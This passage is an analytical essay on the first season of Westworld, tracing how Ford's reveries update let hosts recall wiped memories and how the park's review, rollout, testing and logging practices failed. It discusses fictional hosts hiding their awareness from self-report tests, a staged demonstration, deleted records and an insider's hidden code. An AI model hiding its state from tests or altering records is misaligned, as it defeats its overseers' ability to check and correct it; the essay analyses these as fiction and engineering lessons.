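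Contact alone doesn't seem to be enough. The host who replaces Peter on the porch talks to Dolores every morning and shows no sign of trouble. Rebus spent his last evening with Walter, who shot him, but by the third episode he is back to menacing Dolores. Clementine is a more doubtful case. She works beside Maeve and complains of nightmares, which could be leftover memories, since hosts are programmed to mistake those for dreams. But she tells Maeve that she is *still* having them, so they probably began before Dolores said anything. She also received the reveries directly, which would explain the nightmares more simply than contact with Maeve.

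Hosts do spread information that prompts other hosts to remember or ask questions, roughly as people spread a rumour. Peter says a line to Dolores, and she repeats it to Maeve. Elsie's proposal to examine everyone Peter had talked to would therefore still have been sensible. It would have caught Dolores, though perhaps too late to stop her passing the line to Maeve.

### Akecheta and the hosts who remembered without the update

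The eighth episode of the second season, "Kiksuya", has the best evidence that hosts can remember without the reveries. Akecheta, a host, lives peacefully with a woman named Kohana. He finds a toy maze in the aftermath of the massacre in which Arnold died. The staff then purge his memory of Kohana and turn him into a warrior of the Ghost Nation, a violent tribe. Later he comes across William's companion Logan, naked in the desert and raving about being in the wrong world, and he begins to remember Kohana.

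Akecheta finds Kohana living with another man and carries her off. She is terrified of him until he repeats the words they used to say to each other, and then she remembers too. The staff take her away. After years of searching, Akecheta lets himself be killed to look for her on the other side of death, which turns out to be the laboratory. The technicians there are astonished that he has gone almost a decade without an update. They start a long one and leave him lying there. He gets up and finds Kohana standing lifeless in cold storage.

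The dates matter more than Akecheta's missing decade of updates. He began to remember around the time of Logan's ordeal in the desert, about thirty years before the main story. Ford released the reveries only shortly before the main story, so Akecheta couldn't have received them by then. His memories of Kohana came from a build that the staff had replaced, so he, like Peter, recovered something that was supposed to be gone.

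Akecheta may not be a typical host. He had seen the maze, and by staying alive for so long he avoided the repairs and updates that other hosts went through every few days. That may have helped him keep his memories, but it doesn't explain how he got back the first ones, and it doesn't apply to Kohana.

He also spreads what he has learned by marking the maze inside the scalps of other hosts. This explains a scene in the first episode that puzzled Smythe, in which the Man in Black scalps a card dealer named Kissy and finds a maze on the inside.

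Maeve is a second counterexample. The eighth episode of the first season shows her in the laboratory about a year earlier, after the Man in Black killed her and her daughter. She wouldn't calm down or obey commands, and she begged Ford not to take away the pain, because it was all she had left of her daughter. He wiped her memory anyway, and she cut her own throat with a scalpel. So at least one host defied the staff over a memory before the reveries update, and Arnold's work with Dolores is older still.

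The update was therefore not necessary for hosts to remember, and it wasn't sufficient either, since many updated hosts seemed fine. But it may have made recall much more common. Bernard says early on that the park hasn't had a critical failure in over thirty years, and then three hosts break down within a few days. That is a big change, even allowing for the earlier breakdowns Elsie had on file to compare with Peter's.

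### Recall, deception and planning

Of the hosts' new abilities, recall is by far the most likely to have come from the reveries. Peter speaks lines that the staff can trace to an old role, and Walter shoots hosts he has a history with. Both had apparently received code that let them access purged memories. Akecheta and others accessed such memories on their own, so the reveries seem to have made recall easier and more frequent rather than making it possible.

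There is little evidence that the update made hosts deceptive. Walter and Peter, the two hosts who provide the best evidence of recall, both fail to hide it. Walter shouts about it in front of guests, and Peter threatens Ford to his face. The reveries may have given Dolores more to hide, but she already kept secrets for Arnold decades earlier.

The evidence that the update enabled hosts to plan is mixed. Walter's choice of victims suggests a grudge, but he doesn't try to escape afterwards. Peter wants to get Dolores out of the park but only manages to warn her. Maeve makes an elaborate escape plan, but only after Felix has raised her intelligence, and somebody had written the escape into her code. Before Felix's changes, her best plan is to goad a guest into strangling her, at the start of the sixth episode, so that the staff will take her back to Felix in the laboratory. This only works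 because she remembers where hosts go when they die, so recall does seem to have made planning possible here, but nobody says whether her recall came from the reveries.

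## Why did the park's checks fail, and what did its staff hide?

Software teams often start investigating a bad release by writing a timeline, because people quickly forget how little they knew at each point. The table gives a timeline of the reveries update.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before the first fault | Behavior sends out an official update with the reveries inside it. About 200 hosts receive it. |
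| Day 1 | Bernard points out Clementine's new gesture to Elsie. Sheriff Pickett seizes up. Theresa proposes a rollback, then agrees to wait for diagnostics. |
| That night | Walter shoots the other hosts. Theresa orders a recall. |
| Day 2 | Peter breaks down. The staff stage a robbery as cover, collect the updated hosts and question them. Most go back to work. |
| Episode 2 | Bernard refuses a wider recall. Elsie passes Maeve as fit, and Maeve wakes during repair. |
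| Episodes 3 to 6 | The woodcutter strays. Elsie traces the smuggled data and disappears. |
| Episode 7 | QA, which has rolled back the update by now, blames the reveries in a rigged demonstration. Bernard loses his job, then kills Theresa on Ford's orders. |
| Episode 8 | The company puts Theresa's death down as an accident, and Bernard gets his job back. |

### A change that nobody reviewed

In code review, someone other than the author checks a change for mistakes before it goes into the product, and asks what it is for and what else it might affect. Nobody reviewed the reveries this way. In TVmaze's *The Original Recap*, Bernard works out that Ford added them without telling anyone.

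Two programmers have written about the season as a lesson in how not to run a software team, and both criticise the lack of review. In *What Westworld Can Teach Us About Devops* (2017), David Copeland wants at least one other person to look at every change, including changes to data and machines, so that somebody has to explain why it is needed. Tom Wright's *9 things Westworld can teach us about software engineering* (2020) adds that the rule should cover even very experienced developers. Review also helps more than one person understand each part of a complicated system.

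The two essays differ over what Bernard did. Copeland writes that he only noticed the new code and guessed that it was Ford's. Wright writes that he let it pass out of deference to Ford's seniority. The episode supports Copeland about the release, since Clementine already has the gesture when Bernard points it out. But in TVmaze's account, Bernard later tells Theresa that he has updated 10% of the hosts so far, which suggests that the rollout was still going on. He could have paused it that morning, but he went down to cold storage and complimented Ford on the gestures, so Wright seems right about the deference.

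A reviewer would probably have spotted the problem. Elsie asks about the purged memories as soon as Bernard describes the reveries, but by then some 200 hosts are already running the code.

### Bernard keeps quiet

QA staff can't diagnose the malfunctions because they don't know who added the change, or even that anyone did. Copeland thinks this is true of the staff in general, but Bernard and Elsie, in Behavior, both know about the reveries before the first host fails. When Theresa asks whether the update caused Pickett's seizure, Bernard says he can't rule it out, but he doesn't mention the reveries, the part he has most reason to suspect. After Walter's killings, he agrees that the update is to blame. Westworld Wiki points out that he still doesn't tell her about Ford's unofficial addition. Theresa assumes the mistake was Bernard's and makes him break the news to Ford, who already knows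 and teases him for taking so long.

Because Bernard stayed silent, Theresa had to treat the entire release as suspect. Real software teams often put a risky feature behind a feature flag, a switch that turns it off while the rest of the release keeps running. If the reveries had been behind a flag and Theresa, the head of QA, had known about them, the park might have switched them off without pulling anyone out of a storyline. Even without a flag, her team would have known to look at memory first.

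In the second episode, Elsie remarks that Bernard covered for Ford, according to TVmaze. Later, Theresa asks Bernard about Peter, and he tells her that all the hosts are back to normal.

Theresa and Bernard are also secretly sleeping together. The season doesn't show her going easy on him because of it, and she can be sharp with him at work. But she is responsible for checking what his division releases, and most companies would require an inspector in that position to hand the job to someone else.

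### The rollback that had to wait

A staged rollout limits the damage from a bad release only if somebody stops it when the first machines fail. Engineers try to decide beforehand when to stop, such as when the crash rate passes a certain level. Many teams have the release software stop the rollout automatically at that point, because people often find reasons to continue during an incident. The park released the update to a small group first, but nobody mentions a stopping rule, so Theresa has to argue for one while staff examine Pickett, a host that has already failed.

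Sizemore tells Theresa that the park sells complete immersion in 100 connected storylines. He says the story adjusts if the staff pull one character, but pulling 200 at once will be a disaster. Theresa replies that guests interrupt his stories all the time, and he answers that they do it when they want to.

This is a reasonable point about what guests pay for, but Sizemore doesn't like the update either. That evening he tells Theresa that the hosts are already too lifelike and that he would like to roll the update back. The heads of QA and Narrative both want the old version back, but neither wants to be responsible for a bad day in Sweetwater, so the park keeps the new one running.

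Bernard settles the argument by vouching for Sheriff Pickett's core code. When Theresa asks whether 1,400 guests are in danger, he assures her that the sheriff couldn't hurt anything. He has checked only that the rule against harming guests is still in place. That check is useful, but it doesn't show whether some other part of the host could get around the rule, and it doesn't cover failures that stop short of harming a guest.

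He makes the same argument after Walter's killings, pointing out that Walter kills other hosts all the time and that no guest got hurt. Theresa answers that hosts are allowed only minor improvisations, and this wasn't minor. Her standard, whether the hosts still do what their designers expect, is better for catching a fault early because it doesn't require waiting for an injury.

Bernard also points out that the park has had no critical failure in over thirty years. Theresa thinks this means they are overdue for one. Neither argument is very strong. Thirty years without a critical failure is good evidence about the old software but rather weak evidence about code that Ford has only just added, and "overdue" would make sense only if failures came at regular intervals.

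The delay lasts about a day. During that time Walter kills seven hosts, Peter finds the photograph, and on the second morning Peter whispers to Dolores the line she later repeats to Maeve. A prompt rollback might well have stopped Walter. It is less clear whether it would have prevented Peter's reaction to the photograph, which may have had little to do with the reveries.

Updating a small group first did help. Three of the 200 hosts failed, a rate of 1.5%, so updating the whole park at once might have left about thirty broken hosts among the guests. However, a staged rollout works best when the updated machines can't affect the others. Hosts talk to each other all day, and pausing the release would not stop those conversations.

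### A massacre as cover

Bernard offers to roll the hosts back, clean them up and return them to service. Theresa refuses. She wants every updated host examined and the faulty ones decommissioned. Sizemore has a contingency plan that makes the recall possible overnight, although it had been expected to be a disaster. He moves a saloon robbery forward by a week and makes it twice as bloody, so that the missing hosts will look like casualties.

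The guests suspect nothing, so the park need not worry about what they might tell people. One of them, Craig, was riding with Sheriff Pickett when Pickett seized up. Craig now shoots the bandit leader, Hector, just as Hector begins a speech that Sizemore wrote for the occasion. Craig's wife Lori, who insisted on going back to town after the seizure, happily runs off to find a photographer, and the couple pose with Hector's corpse.

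The robbery also makes the hosts harder to diagnose, because staff give dozens of them a new disturbing memory just before examining them for signs of such memories. Dolores arrives in the laboratory panicking, with Teddy's blood on her face. The programmer who examines her worries about the effect of her father's breakdown, but Dolores has also just watched Teddy die in the street, and no test could easily separate the effects of the two events.

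Engineers generally try to leave a faulty machine as they found it until they have looked at it, though another shoot-out may hardly matter to Dolores, who sees somebody die on most ordinary nights. When she later sees the street full of bodies, TVmaze describes this as a memory of the robbery. The wolf and the burning cart in her vision suggest something older, but the confusion is understandable, and the staff could have made the same mistake.

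### Questions with correct answers

Stubbs begins the examination by having the programmer turn off Dolores's emotions, which calms her but also removes the most visible sign that something is wrong. He then works through a list of questions, including whether she has ever questioned the nature of her reality and whether anyone around her has. In the version that opens the episode, the interviewer also tells her she has nothing to fear as long as she answers correctly.

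The correct answers are easy to work out, so a host who has learned what the staff want to hear will give the same ones as a healthy host. A host might also be affected without knowing it, which could be the more common case. If the reveries work like a subconscious, as Bernard says, Clementine could honestly report that nothing has changed.

Wright calls QA's testing "largely ritualistic" and asks why there was no regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after a change to check that what worked before still works. The complaint is fair, but the obvious regression test would probably have missed the fault. If a tester wiped a host and asked her what she did yesterday, she would pass by saying she didn't know, because the wipe still hides her memories from an ordinary search.

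To find the problem, the testers would have had to either log every time a host's software read a purged memory or watch what hosts did. For instance, they might have put an updated host and an ordinary one in a room with somebody who had killed them both, and compared their behavior.

Later in the season, the staff still rely on the hosts' own reactions. In the seventh episode, Bernard is working through a backlog of diagnostics and shows Hector pictures of the modern world. Hector says they don't look like anything to him. Westworld Wiki's *Trompe L'Oeil* calls this test a self-awareness protocol, but a host who recognised the pictures and lied would give the same answer. In the same episode, technicians freeze the saloon to collect Clementine. Maeve holds still like everyone else, hiding a knife, and they walk straight past her.

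Stubbs dismisses the programmer's doubts about Dolores because she is the oldest host in the park and he can't imagine her going wrong. Bernard makes the same mistake when he relies on the park's thirty years without a failure.

The staff also mishandle the hosts who fail. Park policy is to retire any host that breaches its limits. Ford suggests first finding out why Peter broke down. This is good advice, although Ford has the most to hide. But soon after he leaves, Sylvester drills into Peter's head through the nose, and Bernard and Stubbs put Peter and Walter, the two hosts with the clearest signs of recall, into cold storage. When Elsie asks to rebuild Peter to study the fault, Bernard turns her down. In a serious software incident, a team would normally take the broken machine out of service but keep a copy of its memory and disk so that somebody like Elsie could examine it.

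### What the rollback left in place

By the seventh episode, QA has rolled back the hosts, though nobody mentions when. Maeve keeps remembering, but this doesn't prove that the rollback failed, because she may never have had the update and Felix has since changed her settings. Still, there are good reasons to expect a rollback to fail here.

Rolling back a host removes Ford's code, but she keeps whatever she learned while she had it. Similarly, if a shop's faulty program emails the wrong prices to customers, restoring the old program doesn't remove the emails from their inboxes. The staff can purge the host's new memories, but a purge doesn't overwrite them. It also doesn't affect other hosts she has spoken to, or drawings under a floorboard.

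Copeland recommends immutable infrastructure, in which engineers never modify a running machine. They build a fresh one with the new software and discard the old one, along with anything left over from its past. The closest equivalent in the season is a plan Charlotte Hale announces in the seventh episode. She says the problem is far beyond rollbacks and the company will have to rebuild the hosts from the ground up, within six months according to TVmaze's *Trompe L'Oeil Recap*. This would deal with the leftover memories much better than a rollback, provided that nobody copied them into the new machines. It would also be very expensive, and the staff never try it.

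### Maeve passes her inspection

When Elsie saves Maeve from retirement, she treats the trouble as bad settings and passes her as fit. According to the official synopsis, which Westworld Wiki reproduces, Elsie does this "in order to avoid a recall".

The settings really were bad, so Elsie isn't deceiving anybody here. But the cause remains even though Maeve's success rate with guests, the only sign of the problem that the staff could see, returns to normal. Nobody looks into why Maeve stopped talking in the middle of a speech she has given hundreds of times. While Elsie is working on her, Elsie's assistant asks whether hosts dream. Elsie says there would be no point, and that humans would be in trouble if the hosts remembered what guests do to them, but Maeve has already been remembering for most of the episode.

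Elsie also books the physical examination during which Maeve wakes up. Felix and Sylvester tell no one that she woke, probably because they fear losing their jobs. If they had reported it, the park would have learned very early that a host had woken by herself, threatened the staff and seen the inside of the building. Wright suggests that the repair shop might have reported the problem if it had been on better terms with the other teams. Copeland complains that Behavior and QA blame each other and hide information, which lets people like Felix do as they like.

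### The board's smuggling

The woodcutter's transmitter is part of a scheme by the Delos board. Hale tells Theresa that the board cares about the park's code and research data, and that thirty-five years of it exists only on the premises because Ford has never let a copy leave. The board wants Ford to retire but fears he will erase everything when he leaves. Theresa has been using the woodcutter to get the data out first.

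The board is right about the risk. Copeland lists off-site backups among the park's missing precautions, since one catastrophe could destroy everything the company owns. But making the backup in secret badly hindered the diagnosis, because it added a malfunctioning host who had nothing to do with the reveries, and Elsie spent much of her time on him.

It also gave Theresa, the head of QA, a reason to discourage investigation. She had Bernard ignore his team's concerns about the reveries, according to Refinery29's *Westworld season 1 episode 7 recap* (2016). In the seventh episode she complains that his people have been second-guessing hers, and he promises that this is over. By then Elsie, the programmer who understood the problem best, has followed the transmissions to an abandoned theatre in the park and hasn't come back. The company's system lists her as on leave. In the next episode,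 Bernard has a flash of memory in which he is attacking her.

### Clementine's demonstration

After the smuggling fails, Hale asks Theresa for a "blood sacrifice", a demonstration of how dangerous Ford's creations can be. They choose Clementine. Ford and Bernard watch through a glass wall as a host in a technician's uniform, whom QA has programmed to register as human, beats her until Theresa has both hosts frozen. The staff wipe Clementine's memory of the attack and start again. This time she strikes before he can touch her, and smashes his head against the glass until he drops. She ignores Stubbs's order to freeze, so he shoots her.

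Theresa explains that hosts have been keeping data that a wipe should have removed. The data overloads their decision-making until they can override their basic rules. Bernard asks if she means the hosts are acting on grudges, and she says yes. She accuses him of releasing the code without proper vetting. Hale gives him a chance to blame someone else, but he doesn't mention Ford, and Ford doesn't speak up. Hale then fires Bernard.

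This test is better designed than anything else the staff try. They provoke Clementine in the same way before and after a wipe, and they watch what she does instead of asking her how she feels. For the result to be reliable, they would also have needed to run the scene with a host who had never received the reveries, and to let somebody outside QA inspect Clementine's code.

An inspection would have exposed the tampering. Bernard later tells Theresa that the code was full of obvious signs of human interference, and adds that QA's programmer would be working for him if they were any good. It is also unclear which version Clementine was running. According to Westworld Wiki, she kept the update while all the other hosts lost it. According to The Mary Sue's *Long-Suspected Secrets Got Revealed In Westworld's "Trompe L'Oeil"*, QA reset her to the build from before the update, in which case the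 reveries couldn't have caused anything she did.

The fraud is so damaging because Theresa's explanation is partly true. Some hosts were keeping memories through a wipe, and Walter had apparently acted on a grudge. Bernard admits to Theresa that she was essentially right and that nobody knows how the hosts work. But when Ford exposes the demonstration, he also discredits the sensible warning.

Mind Matters's *Westworld: Episode 7 Review* calls the scheme a plot hole because firing Bernard gains Hale and Theresa nothing. The review also considers the possibility that they hoped he would turn on Ford to save himself. Either way, they were trying to win a fight over who ran the company, and the reveries gave them a convenient accusation against Bernard. Afterwards, Sylvester destroys Clementine's mind with the same drill he used on Peter. Maeve watches this and decides to leave the park.

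### An accident in the records

That night Bernard takes Theresa to a cottage that isn't on any of the park's surveys. Hosts carry out most of the surveys, and Ford has programmed them not to see the cottage. In the basement she finds equipment for building hosts in secret, and plans that show Bernard is a host. Ford arrives and has Bernard kill her.

Bernard then deletes the records that connect him and Ford to Theresa's death, as Gizmodo Australia recounts. The staff find her body where the woodcutter died, with stolen data on her, and conclude that she slipped and fell, according to Showbiz Junkies. Hale finds this very unlike Theresa. But when Ford announces that he knows the demonstration was a hoax, Hale lets Theresa take the blame for it, according to The Mary Sue's *So, You've Realized You're a Robot. Now What?*, and agrees to give Bernard his job back. Ford erases Bernard's memory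 of the murder, as he had promised.

This cover-up damages the park's safety record more than any of the others. Everyone's confidence in the hosts depends on the belief that they can't kill a human. A host has now killed one on the direct order of the man who designed him, but the official history still shows no such case. Anyone who checked it to decide whether the core code could be trusted would find the same reassuring thirty-year record that Bernard quoted to Theresa.

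Wright notes that Behavior staff can edit the hosts' histories to cover their tracks, and advises engineers to treat logs with suspicion and check them against other sources. As a precaution, real systems often send each log entry immediately to a separate machine, where the people who run the first one can't alter it. The safest place for that machine would have been outside the park, but Ford's ban on letting data leave would have ruled that out.

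### Could a good review have stopped Ford?

The trouble goes beyond a lapse in procedure, because Ford largely doesn't have to follow procedures. Wright criticizes him as a "10x developer", programmers' slang for someone supposedly ten times as productive as a colleague. Such a person hoards knowledge and acts alone, and the others gradually stop thinking critically, until nobody else understands the system well enough to test it. Copeland similarly warns about a "lone wolf with keys to the castle".

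Real review systems have the same weakness. On GitHub, a widely used service for storing and reviewing code, a team can require a second person to approve a change before it goes in. By default, though, an administrator can override this requirement. Teams can apply it to administrators too, but someone has to be willing to tell the founder that he must follow it.

Bernard, whom Ford built, would have been the natural reviewer for Ford's code. When Theresa hands Bernard his own blueprint, he says it doesn't look like anything to him. Ford could presumably have also kept him from seeing a few lines of code, and Bernard would have approved them in good faith.

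Copeland proposes dividing the most sensitive powers, for instance by splitting an access key so that two people must use their halves together. This is sound practice in banks and data centres. In the park, it would work only if the second half went to a human who could read the code and Ford had no other way in. But Ford has a private laboratory, listens to the board's conversations, and can give any host an order.

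The reply has limits, however, because the park was careless with everybody's access, not only Ford's. Felix, who is employed to repair bodies, not to program, raises Maeve's intelligence past its normal limit without setting off an alarm. Ford's full access as a founder doesn't explain that, and the alert Copeland recommends for this setting could have caught it.

Review could also have helped even if Ford had ignored the result. If the release notes had listed the reveries and Elsie's question about purged memories, Theresa would have known what to suspect when Pickett seized up. She already wanted a rollback that afternoon, but she didn't know the reason Bernard had, which was strong enough to outweigh Sizemore's storylines.

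## Was the update an accident or Ford's plan?

In the first episode, Ford accepts that the reveries were his mistake. In the last, he tells Dolores that Arnold gave her an update of the same name about thirty-five years earlier, and that it changed her. Ford therefore knew roughly what reveries could do before he added them to the release.

### Ford's mistake

After Walter's killings, Bernard has to tell Ford that the update is at fault, but he avoids calling the reveries a mistake. Westworld Wiki recounts that Ford notices this and accepts the blame. He then says that evolution depends on mistakes. He thinks human evolution is over, now that people can cure any disease and may one day raise the dead.

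On a first viewing, Ford sounds gracious about a bug. Smythe, who rewatched the season in 2018, hears a hint that Ford makes mistakes on purpose to help the hosts evolve. The conversation fits both interpretations because Ford accepts the blame without explaining what he was trying to do.

Arnold had the same thought about mistakes long before. During his private sessions with Dolores, he considered resetting her to an earlier build, and she asked whether she had done something wrong. He left her as she was after realising, according to a chronology on Fandom, that mistakes are part of evolution.

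### Arnold's reveries

In the third episode, Ford gives Bernard a misleading account of Arnold. He says Arnold imagined the steps towards consciousness as a pyramid. When Bernard asks what was at the top, Ford answers, "Never got there," according to the dialogue on IMDb. He adds that his business partners were "more than happy to scrub [Arnold] from the records".

In the finale, Ford repairs Dolores in an old laboratory and tells her about the maze, a test of empathy and imagination that Arnold devised after giving up on the pyramid. In Smythe's notes on the episode, Ford tells her, "Eventually you solved his maze," and says the key was "a simple update that he [Arnold] made to you, called the reveries". Ford's two accounts don't quite contradict each other, since Arnold abandoned the pyramid and nobody reached the top, but from the one he heard, Bernard could only have concluded that the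 experiment had failed.

The flashbacks and Ford's account give roughly this order of events:

1. Arnold gives Dolores the reveries and sets her on the maze.
2. He decides that she is alive and tells Ford that they can't open the park.
3. Ford doesn't believe him and wants to reset her to an earlier build.
4. Arnold merges her with Wyatt, a murderous character that he and Ford had been developing, and has her kill the other hosts with Teddy's help.
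5. On Arnold's instructions, she shoots him. She then shoots Teddy and herself.
6. Ford opens the park anyway, with William's investment.

Until the finale, Ford looked like a possible murderer. After the ninth episode, *That Reveal and 6 Other Major Westworld Developments* (Hoffman, 2016) still suggested that Dolores might have killed Arnold because Ford told her to.

It is less clear how close Dolores came to consciousness in those early days. In a flashback to the graveyard where the maze ends, Arnold asks her whose voice he has been wanting her to hear. She apologises and says she doesn't understand. Arnold tells her she is very close, and then that she is alive. Smythe takes this to mean that she wasn't conscious yet and that Ford may have been right to doubt that she was. Criminal Element also concludes she wasn't truly conscious then.

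Ford had seen one host, Dolores, come close enough to consciousness to convince Arnold, the park's other founder, after she had been given the reveries, the maze and a lot of private coaching. That is weaker evidence than Ford's remark about a "simple update" suggests, but it should have been enough to make him careful with the code.

Nobody says what happened to Arnold's version afterwards. Ford may have removed it from Dolores. If any of it stayed in her, she might not have needed the new update.

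### Did Ford make an honest mistake?

Ford had an ordinary reason to add the reveries. He likes lifelike hosts, and the gestures make them more lifelike. He also wants to know why Peter broke down, while Theresa only wants Peter gone. Three hosts also fail within about a day of each other, which draws QA's attention to the update, and someone with a secret plan is unlikely to have wanted that.

Still, Ford knew that the last time a host had reveries, his partner decided she was alive and arranged his own death because of it. It is very hard to believe that Ford brought the code back under the same name and expected only better gestures.

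The second season makes this harder still. Ford meets Akecheta in the park one night and tells him to gather his people when the "death-bringer" returns for Ford. The death-bringer is Dolores, whom Akecheta associates with Arnold's death. The chronology on Fandom places this meeting shortly before the main story. If that is right, Ford was already expecting her before Sheriff Pickett froze on the trail. (The writers may not have had this scene in mind when they wrote the first season.)

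The update may still have been partly an honest mistake. Ford may have intended the hosts to remember, but not to seize up in front of guests. In that case, he told Bernard the truth about the faults but left out everything else.

### Was it sabotage?

Insider sabotage is deliberate damage to an organisation's systems by someone with legitimate access. Much of what Ford does fits this definition. He hides code in an official release, lets Bernard take the blame for it and has Theresa killed. On the night of his party, the retired hosts leave cold storage and a lockdown traps the staff in the control room. Charlotte Hale has just told him that the board voted unanimously to remove him, which gives him a motive, though his preparations began well before that vote.

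Sabotage alone doesn't easily explain the update, because Ford didn't need the reveries to wreck the park. He can give any host an order. The hosts who come out of the woods at the party are from cold storage, and in TVLine's *Westworld EPs Dish Dolores' Decision, Ford's Plan, Other Parks And Season 2* (2016), Lisa Joy explained that they had all had the drill up the nose and weren't as aware as Dolores. Presumably they were following instructions. If Ford had only wanted a massacre, these hosts would have been enough, and an update that made a sheriff collapse in public would have been a pointless risk.

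Ford deliberately sabotaged Delos by ruining its business and helping get its directors shot. But he seems to have wanted at least one host to do the shooting without an order, which required hosts who could remember.

### A plan with uncertain results

Ford explains himself to Bernard in the church just before the party. According to Showbiz Junkies' recap, he says that the hosts needed time and that suffering led to their awakening. *The Dharma of Westworld*, in the Buddhist magazine Tricycle, quotes him telling Dolores that suffering was Arnold's key insight: "The pain that the world is not as you want it to be." Ford began to understand this only when Arnold died and he suffered himself.

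Refinery29 connects this to the update. In its interpretation, suffering anchors memories with a feeling of loss, and Ford planted the reveries once he felt the hosts were ready. This would also explain why he waited so long. Before the park opened, hosts had a few years of memories at most, and no guest had ever hurt them. Thirty-five years later, the reveries had far more to draw on.

TheWrap's *Untangling the Many Complex Plot Threads in the ‘Westworld’ Season Finale* describes a plan that Ford carried out over three decades, and Frame Rated describes a similar "long-game method". They may be right, but most of the evidence is Ford's own word, and he has already misled Bernard about Arnold. Ford also kept erasing what hosts had learned during those decades. Hoffman notes that Bernard had found out he was a host before, and he had apparently lost the memory. Perhaps Ford was waiting until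 the hosts could defend themselves, or perhaps he changed his mind late in life and made the earlier years sound more purposeful than they were. Either way, he released the reveries deliberately.

Ford could not have been sure what the hosts would do. When Felix revives Bernard in the finale, Bernard tells Maeve that a handful of hosts have woken over the years and that most of them go insane, so giving 200 hosts access to their worst memories was a gamble. Burmon, in *Westworld's Other Revolution Is Scientific*, saw something similar as early as the fourth episode. He describes Ford as a man with a catalyst who won't discuss his hypothesis, and who is now "more interested in science than engineering".

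Ford may not have planned for Peter to find the photograph. It shows William's fiancée, and William dropped it in the park about thirty years before Peter picked it up at the ranch. Ford couldn't have counted on that unless he found the picture and put it there himself. Smythe remarks that only a small piece of it stuck out of the ground, almost as if somebody had programmed Peter to find it. The season never explains how the photograph got to the ranch.

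The season best fits the reading that Ford made the change deliberately but could not fully predict its results. Maeve and Dolores are harder to explain this way, because Ford seems to have predicted what both would do rather well.

### Maeve leaves the train

During Maeve's escape, Sylvester discovers that someone using Arnold's name has changed her code far more than Felix did. One of the changes lets her wake herself up, which may be why she woke on the operating table in the second episode. When she asks Bernard for an explanation, he shows her that the whole escape is scripted, and she refuses to believe him.

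Gizmodo Australia reports that the next item in the script is "Mainland Infiltration". Maeve boards the train with a note from Felix giving her daughter's location, though she hadn't seemed very interested when he handed it to her. Then she sees a mother and daughter sitting together and gets off.

In IGN's *Westworld Creators Talk Season 2 and Ford's Plan* (2016), Nolan pointed out that Maeve's next step in the script "is not what she does". He also said he filmed her journey to the train with a steady camera and switched to a handheld one when she turns back. In TVLine's *Westworld EPs Tackle Burning Finale Q*, he called her turning back "potentially the first real choice that she's ever made". On a podcast that Kotaku reported, he left out "potentially". *Westworld showrunners confirm little-known fact about season 1 finale* (Stolworthy, 2017) reports that he and Joy confirmed at a television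 festival in March 2017 that Maeve had acted freely.

Gizmodo Australia adds that this makes Maeve, not Dolores, the first host to exercise free will. Maeve gets off the train during Ford's speech, only a few minutes before Dolores shoots him at the end of it.

The creators' comments make their intent clear, but Ford's part remains vague. Nolan told IGN that Ford had "apparently" reprogrammed Maeve, and when the interviewer asked about that word, he said the audience shouldn't assume anything. After the finale, Refinery29 wondered whether her return to the park was also part of Ford's narrative. She might even have been following a deeper instruction, since somebody programmed her to love her daughter.

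If Ford wrote Maeve's escape script and meant her to follow it, her leaving the train to find her daughter is the clearest case of a host doing something he hadn't planned. It did little harm to his plan. Criminal Element suggests that her real job was to keep security busy during the party, and she had done that by the time she reached the train. The reveries may also have helped her remember her daughter, in which case one of Ford's changes to Maeve caused another to fail.

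### Dolores shoots Ford

Ford leaves Dolores in the laboratory with the gun that killed Arnold. She imagines Arnold in the chair opposite her. His voice turns into Ford's and then her own, and she sees herself sitting there. Upstairs, Ford tells his guests about a new story with a villain named Wyatt and a killing, "this time by choice". Dolores walks up behind him and shoots him.

TVLine asked the creators whether Dolores was simply doing what Ford wanted, as she always had. Nolan replied that dictating an action is different from understanding that it will happen. He had told IGN much the same, adding that Ford would have betrayed his own point if he had programmed the shooting.

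The distinction is reasonable, since a person can give someone an opportunity, knowing they will take it, without forcing them to. But Ford did more than give Dolores an opportunity. He chose what to tell her about her past, handed her the weapon and kept a killer's personality within reach. Doux Reviews (2016) asks what free will can mean for Dolores when Ford knows beforehand what she will do with it. His foreknowledge seems less of a problem for her free will than how much he arranged.

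In the earlier killing, Smythe notices that Dolores's eyelids flicker just after Arnold says the line about violent delights. Dolores then fires, which looks like a response to a command. At the party, Bernard whispers the same line, but by then she has already picked up the gun and crossed the crowd, and he doesn't appear to be speaking to her. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the two killings differ.

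Mind Matters (2023) objects that a host on the verge of waking up shouldn't have ended up exactly where Ford wanted her, dying on a beach in front of an audience. The order of scenes partly answers this, because she hears her own voice only after the beach scene, in the laboratory. She could have been following a script on the beach and making up her own mind at the party.

Nolan doesn't think free hosts have to be mysterious. He told TVLine that programs become harder to predict as they grow more complicated, even though someone who went through the code piece by piece should be able to work out what it will do. If so, Ford could have been unsure what his hosts would do even if they always followed their code.

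### Who was surprised?

Whether an event was "unplanned" depends a great deal on who was supposed to have planned it.

| What happened | Behavior and QA | The Delos board | Ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts recalled old roles | Surprised | Surprised, then used it against Bernard | Very probably intended it |
| Pickett, Walter and Peter broke down | Surprised | Surprised | May have expected trouble, but probably not these faults |
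| Maeve broke out | Surprised | Surprised | Apparently scripted it |
| Maeve left the train | Didn't know she was there | Didn't know she was there | Unknown; it wasn't in the script |
| Dolores shot Ford | Surprised | Surprised | Expected it |

The company was partly willing, though. William, who has become the Man in Black by the time of the main story, owns most of the park and has spent years looking for a host who could really fight back. When Clementine comes out of the trees and shoots him in the arm, he is delighted.

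Viewers got more warning than anyone at Delos. Joy told TVLine that the flies were the only creatures in the park that nobody had programmed, and that Dolores slapping one in the first episode was "a harbinger of things to come".

### A secret history instead of an explanation

Gary Varner calls the ending a "bait and switch" in Mind Matters' *Westworld Episode 10 Review (Part Two)*. He expected to watch machines come to life and perhaps learn how. Instead, he argues, the writers reveal that some hosts had been waking up for years and Ford had kept wiping them, so the problem of consciousness was solved before the show began and nobody explains how. Digital Trends similarly complains that Dolores "becomes a person simply by acknowledging that she has a self".

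The best reply is that Dolores probably hadn't finished waking up before. If Smythe is right about the graveyard, viewers do see her become conscious in the scene with the two chairs. The secret history also explains things that the first episode doesn't, such as why Ford was interested in memory and why he told nobody about the code. It doesn't explain how recognising a voice as its own could make a machine conscious, so Varner's criticism stands on that point.

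He does give the writers credit for Maeve. He suggests that a robot with two conflicting instructions and no rule for choosing between them might have the beginnings of a self if it somehow managed to choose, though he expects a real robot would just glitch.

### What is left of the warning about accidents

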